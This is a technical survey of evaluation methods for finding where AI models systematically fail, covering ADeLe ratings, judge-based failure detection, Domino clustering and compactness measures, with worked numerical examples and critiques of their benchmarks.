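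A model that gets a question wrong may list the skills for a wrong solution, so Moayeri and colleagues checked the relevance of the skills separately for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and incorrectly. The skill labels are least certain for the hardest questions, where failures matter most in such an analysis.

### Rating questions and predicting failure

Skill labels such as "trigonometry" give little information about how hard a question is. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes ADeLe, which replaces yes-or-no conditions with ratings. ADeLe has 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each runs from 0 to "5 or above", with written definitions and examples for every level. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.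 On a sample, its agreement with a consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. The calculation at each level leaves out questions rated higher on any other scale, so that other demands don't interfere. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical question in the school maths set GSM8K requires levels 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5% of the set correctly. On the hard part of OlymMATH, where the ratings are often 4 or 5, it got 13.3%. The ratings help explain this gap between two benchmarks that both supposedly test mathematical reasoning.

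Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models. It estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly from 19 ratings of the question, including an additional one for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured the predictor's quality by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The table combines averages from their 2025 preprint and the supplement to the published paper.

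| Ratings used | Unseen questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except the three below | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, volume and difficulty of guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

These are the clearest predictions of failure on unseen questions among the methods in this group. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the predictor on familiar tasks, but did slightly worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks. It also took 300 hours of computing for each model studied, while the predictor took four seconds once the ratings were ready.

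However, the last row of the table shows that much of the success has little to do with the abilities in the profile. The three ratings in that row measure how unusual a question is, how much material it contains and whether a model could guess the answer. On their own, they provide more than half of the improvement over guessing. On new benchmarks, the full predictor also lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, the more advanced type in the study. The strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's now old o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the set has too few extremely difficult ones.

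Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, says the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. The corresponding figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds. But two similar phrasings of a question would usually get the same ratings, so this approach can't predict failures that depend on phrasing.

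### When there is no simple wrong answer

Requests for poems or advice don't have a recorded answer, as maths problems do. To apply EvalTree to such requests, Zeng and colleagues used comparisons between two models' answers as the failure label. A weakness is then relative to the other model, so poetry won't appear as a weak group if both models write equally bad poems.

People's votes can also be misleading. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B. The group included many toxic requests. GPT-4 tended to refuse these, which was right by its developer's standard, but voters preferred the models that complied.

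Developers of chat products often rely on complaints and other signs of dissatisfaction to find failures. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how many failures this approach misses. The study used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT exchanges from 2023 and 2024. Three recent language models tagged each turn with signals, such as the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then used only a summary of the tags, not the conversation itself, to judge whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown it.

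By this measure, 63% of the conversations failed. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of them, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed. In the most common types of invisible failure, the user left abruptly, ChatGPT pursued a different goal from the user's, or ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence.

A slice search that used complaints as its failure label would miss most of these failures, and those it caught would come disproportionately from certain subjects. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is wrong. In creative writing, the typical failure was an unnoticed mismatch with the user's goal. The search could therefore make programming look like a weakness and creative writing look like a strength, even if the model failed equally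 often at both.

The 79% figure needs careful interpretation, though, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. A user's departure is also hard to interpret, because people leave when they have what they need as well as when they give up.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The original rate is hard to reconcile with the larger study. If 41.7% of all the single-message conversations there were failures, about 98% of the longer ones would have to be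 failures to reach 63% overall. Either the judge is extremely strict with longer conversations, or the two samples are not comparable.

### Trusting the judge

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether there was a failure and whether it was visible for 94% of conversations when they worked from the summaries, compared with 86% when they worked from the full conversations. Higher agreement means the procedure is more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Both judges read the same summary, so they would probably both miss a factual error that the tags missed. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand while developing the method, but they don't measure the final labels against a large set of human ones, noting that checking a single conversation can take extensive research.

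They argue that the judge is reliable because it is much more capable than the models that wrote the original answers. That doesn't apply to the second experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of similar models. If it has learned something false, it may both state it in an answer and accept it as a judge. Kim and colleagues found, using multiple-choice questions, that different models often share such errors. Some of the fall from 41.7% to under 10% could therefore come from failures that the judge misses, although newer models surely make fewer mistakes.

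Errors that the judge shares with the model can also hide a slice. Suppose a model fails on 30% of sarcastic questions because it takes them literally, and on 10% of all others. If the judge also takes the question literally in two-thirds of those failures, it will accept the answers, and the slice's error rate will appear to be 10%, the same as for other questions. If the judge also decides which questions are sarcastic, it will leave the ones it misreads out of the slice. SWD's correction for noisy attributes wouldn't solve this, because it assumes labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's failures. A better check is to have people label a random sample of questions, including some that the judge left out of the slice, and assess the answers without seeing the judge's decisions.

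## Domino: finding groups first and naming them afterwards

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first groups images on which a model makes similar mistakes, then looks for a phrase that describes each group. It needs neither the criterion that SemSlicer requires from its user nor the tags that PRIME assigns to images before it searches.

### Forming the groups

Domino works on embeddings. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings, so photographs of snowy streets lie close together even if nobody has labelled them "snow". Domino uses CLIP for everyday photographs, which embeds images and phrases in the same space. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on medical data paired with doctors' reports.

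An ordinary clustering algorithm would group the snowy streets whether or not the model got them right. Domino therefore fits a mixture model to three things at once: each example's embedding z, its true label y and the model's prediction ŷ. A mixture model assumes that every example comes from one of several hidden groups. Here, group j holds a share P(j) of the examples, its embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud around their own average, and it has its own proportions of labels and predictions. The algorithm adjusts all of these to maximise

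Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)ᵞ × P(ŷᵢ | j)ᵞ,

where i runs over the examples and j over the groups.

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose that 90% of the photographs in each of groups A and B show birds, and that the model predicts "bird" for 90% of group A but only 10% of group B. If the model misses the bird in a photograph, then with γ = 1 the label and prediction multiply the odds that the photograph belongs to group B rather than group A by 9. With γ = 10, the value in Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments, they multiply the odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The embedding can still cancel this factor, because Domino reduces large embeddings to 128 dimensions, and a ratio of 1.19 in favour of group A in each dimension would be enough. If γ is too small, the inputs within each group look alike but the groups have ordinary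 error rates, whereas if it is too large, each group consists of one kind of error but its inputs may have little else in common.

Domino fits 25 groups and ranks them by how much the proportion of each class differs between the predictions and the labels. Group B would rank high, because 90% of its labels but only 10% of its predictions are "bird". The ranking can miss groups in which opposite errors cancel out. If half of a group's photographs show birds and the model gets every photograph wrong, half of the predictions are still "bird", so the difference is zero. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting the fit from groups that each contain almost only one kind of answer, such as missed birds.

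Before Domino, *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) searched the tested model's own final layer for the compact region, above a minimum size, with the highest average loss. In a classifier that predicts gender from faces, the five regions it found consisted mostly of profile views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test examples by the training data that shaped the model's predictions on them. The method estimates how leaving out each training example would change the loss on each test example, then clusters test examples with similar results. One group contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that did most to raise the loss on this group all contained clock hands, which look a little like snakes.

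### Finding a name

To name a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for cars and one for snow. A group of snowy cars might average (0.9, 0.5), and all cars (0.9, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "car" would score 0.9 and "snow" 0.5, so Domino would name the group "car". The subtraction lowers the scores to 0 for "car" and 0.4 for "snow", so Domino picks "snow" instead.

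Domino can only choose descriptions from a list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by putting "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For portraits, a language model filled the gaps in 30 templates. Domino compares a group with its whole class, not with similar images that the model got right, so the phrase it chooses describes what the group looks like, which may not be what caused the errors. *CB-SLICE* applied this naming step to a group of women whose sex a classifier had got wrong. The resulting phrases included "man", which repeats the error without explaining it.

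A good name can help a developer decide what to fix. Among the photographs of cars that a standard ImageNet classifier missed, Domino found one group that appeared to show car interiors and another that appeared to show racing cars. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out that a maker of self-driving cars may not care about the interiors, while a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a lot about the racing cars.

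### Planting failures to find

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures in images and medical recordings, as Chung and colleagues had done in tables. Eyuboglu's team altered the training data in one of three ways.

| Type of slice | How they planted it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | one kind of example makes up only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlation | the label is correlated with another attribute, at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
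| Noisy labels | 1% to 30% of the labels for one kind of example are wrong | 327 |

For example, if most of the birds in the training data appear against the sky, a classifier may miss birds against other backgrounds and report birds in empty skies. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a classifier on each altered dataset and kept it if its accuracy on the planted slice was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. This gave 1,235 settings, 984 of them with everyday photographs.

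For each planted slice, Eyuboglu and colleagues took the group that matched it best and measured precision-at-10, the share of the group's ten most typical members that belong to the slice. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, including Spotlight. A method that misses the planted slice may still have found a real failure, because the classifier may also fail on groups that nobody planted. To rule this out, they also simulated predictions whose errors outside the planted slice followed no pattern. On photographs, the simulated model was right 40% of the time on the slice and 75% elsewhere. Domino's average precision-at-10 was 0.57, so on average more than four of the ten most typical images came from outside the slice.

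Two results weaken the case for Domino's design. With real classifiers and everyday photographs, CLIP's embedding was no better for finding groups than an embedding from a network trained only on images, though Domino still needs CLIP to name the groups. On correlation slices in these photographs, the mixture model did worse than grouping the images by label and prediction. This makes sense, because if a classifier relies on sky to recognize birds, most of the birds it misses are in photographs without sky. Correlation slices make up 57% of the settings, so the benchmark contains many problems that hardly need a search.

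The top phrase was the planted slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the settings with photographs, depending on the type of slice. The name was among the top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of these settings.

Wang and colleagues' method scored higher than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. On Plumb and colleagues' test with artificial pictures, it found 91% of the planted failures to Domino's 64%, but 15% of its groups were false discoveries, compared with 7% of Domino's.

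Precision-at-10 gives no information about the rest of a group. *CB-SLICE* ran Domino on a bird classifier trained on photographs in which waterbirds usually appear on water and land birds on land. On average, 53% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group belonged to the planted slice, but only 5% of the whole group did.

Precision-at-10 also doesn't measure completeness, the share of the images fitting a description that the group includes. A group can get a perfect score with only ten images from a planted slice of 500. *GH-ESD* explains that earlier work mainly reported precision because found and planted slices can split or merge, so recall depends on how one matches them. *CB-SLICE* argues against rewarding completeness, since a broad slice such as blond men may contain several different failures. That is reasonable for sorting errors by cause, but a developer who wants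 to know whether a model fails on blond men needs to see all of them, including those the model classified correctly.

### Twenty photographs of snow

Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 10% of stop signs, in snow and elsewhere. A clustering method then returns a group of 20 photographs.

| Photographs of stop signs | Number | Missed signs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| with snow | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
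| without snow | 1,600 | 160 | 0.10 |
| the group found | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

All 20 photographs show snow, and the model missed the sign in every one. An engineer would probably conclude that the model fails in snow, but can't tell how often from the group alone, because it leaves out the other 20 errors in snow and the 360 snowy photographs in which the model found the sign. Twenty errors among 400 snowy photographs mean only that the error rate in snow is at least 5%. If the dataset had just 40 snowy photographs, the same group would mean that the error rate is at least 50%.

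Such a group can appear even when the method works as intended. Domino's label and prediction terms are meant to separate missed signs from detected ones, so a large γ tends to put the failures and successes in snow into different groups.

Wang and colleagues' results on news articles show how far this separation can go. Their classifier sorted 7,600 articles into four topics and made 475 errors. They report nine groups totalling 452 articles, on which the classifier's accuracy was 3%, so these groups held about 92% of all the errors. One group contained 45 business articles that the classifier had labelled "world". Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may give this label to any text that names a country. Testing this would require the business articles that name a country and that the classifier labelled correctly, but the group contains none of them.

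### What people conclude from the groups

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people draw the wrong conclusion from such groups. They trained an image classifier to recognise objects in everyday scenes and planted no errors. For five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four groups from each of three sources:

- Domino.
- PlaneSpot, a method from Plumb and colleagues that clusters the tested model's own embeddings together with its confidence.
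- A baseline that picks misclassified images at random.

This gave 60 groups. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. For each group, they looked at the top 20 images, with the errors outlined in red, and described one kind of image on which the model does badly. They also marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people described each group, giving 180 descriptions.

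Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each description. They used CLIP to rank the images of that object by similarity to the description, went through the top 80 by hand, and kept up to 40 that fitted. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points lower than on the 100 images closest to a plain prompt, such as "a photo of broccoli". They found at least 15 fitting images for 136 of the descriptions and left out the other descriptions.

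Only 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. That test treated the descriptions as independent, even though three people had described each group. Domino probably helps, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups would have led a developer to work on a weakness that is small or doesn't exist.

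Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the 20 images (about 13, compared with 9). But descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct about as often as descriptions overall (60% compared with 61%, for Domino and PlaneSpot together). The snow example suggests this result, since a description can fit every image in a group and also fit hundreds of successes outside it.

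All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For example, they all described one group as broccoli on pizza. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the groups. Domino's automatic naming step returns a single top phrase, which would hide this uncertainty.

The percentages depend heavily on the method used to find images that fit a description. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in two other ways.

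| Fitting images | Compared with | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closest to the description | images closest to the object's name | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| closest to the description | all images of the object | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| closer to the description than to the object's name | all images of the object | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The order of the three sources stayed the same, and a good fit never predicted correctness. But the overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68%, so the study is better evidence for how the methods compare than for how often people are right. The participants were also students looking at familiar objects. Doctors looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that the students would miss, or have strong expectations that mislead them.

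Several participants asked to see more images than the 20 in the group, and one wanted to retrieve others to check the description. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing people counter-evidence: images that fit the description but that the model got right. In the snow example, a few of the 360 successes would raise doubts.

### Measuring coherence without attributes

The planted-slice benchmarks are circular. Domino is meant to find failures that no recorded attribute describes, but Eyuboglu and colleagues needed recorded attributes or subclasses to plant the slices and score the results. A method gets no credit for finding a real failure outside those attributes or subclasses.

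Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, raise this objection and offer a measure of coherence that needs no attributes. They link every image in the dataset to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding. The compactness of a group S is

MC(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of images in the group, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the k nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. It is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to the same group. Only groups of equal size are comparable, because the whole dataset would score k, the highest possible value.

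This measure partly addresses the problem with the snow photographs. Suppose k is 10 and the 20 missed signs are scattered at random among the 400 snowy photographs, which lie apart from all the others. Each missed sign would then have an average of 10 × 19/399, or about 0.5, nearest neighbours in the group. If the 20 photographs instead formed a separate cluster, perhaps because snow covered the signs, the score could approach 10. So a group scores badly if it leaves out its members' close neighbours, including those the model got right.

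When Yu and colleagues narrowed a known slice in a set of portraits, for instance from blond people to blond women, compactness always rose. Variance, a common measure of spread, should fall as a slice narrows, but it sometimes rose. In the appendix of an earlier version of their paper, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), variance is 36.2 for blond people and 39.6 for blond men.

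Yu and colleagues then built a method, MCSD, that searches for high loss and high compactness together. It gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and λ sets the importance of compactness. The weights can add up to no more than a chosen share of the dataset. The table gives the results on 886 settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, with precision-at-10 first and compactness second.

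| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% / 6.22 | 61.1% / 7.81 | 60.6% / 8.71 |
| Domino | 36.2% / 4.14 | 52.5% / 4.06 | 51.7% / 5.53 |
| Spotlight | 32.3% / 4.78 | 28.7% / 2.67 | 43.2% / 4.20 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% / 2.93 | 18.1% / 1.59 | 29.4% / 3.30 |

MCSD maximises compactness directly, so its high compactness is expected. Its gain of about 9 to 11 points in precision over Domino is better evidence. Compactness and precision rank the four methods in the same order, except that Domino and Spotlight swap places on correlation slices. Yu and colleagues reasonably take this as support for compactness, but the comparison covers only four methods and again relies on slices planted with known attributes. Compactness also depends on the quality of the embedding. If the embedding places snow-covered signs far apart, a real failure on them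 will look incoherent.

A compact group still needs a description. In driving scenes, MCSD found a group in which the sampled images of pedestrians were all taken at night. The detector's average precision, a score that combines how many of the pedestrians it finds with how many of its detections are correct, was 53.8% on this group and 71.4% overall. Night is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't give the score for all night scenes. Yu and colleagues inferred the pattern from sampled images, and Johnson and colleagues' participants often made mistakes when they did the same.

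### Turning a name into a rule

A rule over recorded attributes avoids this problem. "Snow = yes" selects all 400 snowy photographs, so its error rate of 10% is calculated over the 360 successes as well as the failures. Slice Finder, DivExplorer and PRIME return slices defined by such rules, so each slice contains every input that matches its rule. A slice's error rate can still be too high by chance, and if a model wrote the tags, the rule may miss snowy photographs that the model did not tag "snow".

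*FailureAtlas* (2025) describes recent work as moving from clustering first to tagging first, because clusters often lacked a coherent theme. Clustering can still draw attention to a cause that nobody recorded. A developer can combine the two by treating a cluster's name as a proposed rule and applying it to new data, including examples the model got right.

This need not take much labelling. In a random sample of 500 new photographs of stop signs, about 100 would show snow. If the model missed the sign in 10 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate in snow would be about 6% to 17%, low enough to rule out that it usually fails there. Searching for "snow" with CLIP would find 100 such photographs faster, but it would tend to find the clearest ones, and the model might do better on those than on snowy photographs in general.
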